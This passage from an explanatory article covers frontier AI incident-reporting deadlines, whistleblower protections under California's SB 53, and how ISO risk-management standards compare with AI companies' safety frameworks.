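| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
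| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The three states also require a report to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

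OpenAI could be fined for violating its framework even if the break-in was not a critical safety incident. But OpenAI had not rated the models involved as Critical, so the framework did not require full safeguards during development. A stricter framework would have given California a stronger case.

SB 53 would have made a clearer difference to xAI's late model card for Grok 4. The law didn't exist when xAI released the model, but it now requires a summary of the risk assessments by the day a model comes out. A prosecutor could prove a breach by comparing the summary's date with the model's release date, without judging the quality of the tests.

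SB 53 may offer less protection to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October. It prohibits retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, and Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with one, METR. Other California employment laws may still protect him.

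According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees in California can also enforce these protections by suing over retaliation and can recover their legal fees, but only the attorney general can seek fines. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel.

The public will learn about most incidents only in general terms. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports starting in January 2027, and New York's office must do so starting in January 2028. Each report must aggregate the incident information and leave out names. Readers may learn how many critical incidents developers reported, but not which company had the most or which protections failed.

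### What technical standards could add

Technical standards could supply some of the methods that the laws leave out. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a guide to managing risk in any organisation. Managers define what they are assessing and the criteria they will use, identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and consequences, compare the results with the criteria, and address the risks that are too high. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this process to AI.

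These standards make top management responsible for the risks and a separate body responsible for overseeing how managers handle them. They also call for adequate resources and continual improvement. A company therefore has to check whether its whole approach is working, as well as whether its latest model passed its tests.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that the standards and the frameworks each contain something the other lacks.

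| Matter | Company frameworks | Established standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Thresholds for particular abilities, with tests and protections attached | Little that is specific to advanced AI |
| Outside testing | Sometimes included, though companies differ on when and how much | Rarely included |
| Reporting incidents | Included in some frameworks | Not explicit in the general standards |
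| Meaning of risk | Often left unstated | Defined |
| Reasons for a threshold | Often left unstated | Required |
| Resources for risk management | Unclear or missing in most | Required |

The researchers want companies to connect their thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm, so that the same level means a similar risk everywhere. OpenAI, for example, has a High level for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but readers can't tell from its framework whether a model at High for one is about as dangerous as a model at High for the other. If the risks differ, OpenAI could be spending too much on one set of safeguards and too little on the other.

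They also want companies to specify in advance how they can respond to a poor result, such as by strengthening protections, halting development or not releasing the model. Existing standards give companies little help in working out who should make these decisions, because a business built around frontier AI needs different arrangements from a corporation that also sells many other products.

This comparison is not independent of the other assessments. Three of its authors worked at SaferAI, and Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code, so it is unsurprising that the memo, SaferAI's criteria and the Code agree on many points. Their shared recommendations have a long record in medicine and aviation, but that doesn't show how well they will work for AI.

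Adopting ISO 31000 would not give the companies a common risk tolerance, because each organisation chooses its own criteria. The standard also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities as well as harms. A company could therefore count lost sales from a delayed release as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. In their later paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for this reason.

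That paper examines each stage of risk management, from setting criteria to deciding whether to deploy a model, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types. The examples here come from the companies' frameworks.

| Type of problem | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lack a scientific or technical consensus | Nobody can reliably estimate how far a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe | Research |
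| AI practice conflicts with established risk management | Companies set thresholds for abilities without first stating how much risk they accept | Agreement on how to combine the two approaches |
| Experts agree, but companies don't follow through | The EU's Code requires open-ended testing, but few frameworks promise it | Rules and enforcement |

Standards bodies can act fastest on the last type, because they only have to write down what people already accept. If they settled the first type by vote, the official method might not work. The paper doesn't cover governance, so its list leaves out questions such as who should audit a developer.

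Even where experts agree, standards take a long time to write and revise because the bodies that write them work by consensus among many participants. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. If Anthropic kept revising its policy as often as it did between February and July 2026, it would publish about 50 versions in that time.

Standards bodies could reduce the problem by putting the parts that change quickly in a separate document, maintained by a smaller technical group. Tests for biological or cyber abilities might need replacing every few months, while definitions of risk, the duties of a risk officer and the contents of a safety report could stay the same for years.

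A finished standard could influence companies without a new law. Signatories to the EU's Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. In California and New York, the first of the ten topics is how a company incorporates national and international standards into its framework. But neither state requires a company to adopt any particular standard, so a developer that rejected one could comply by describing what it does instead.
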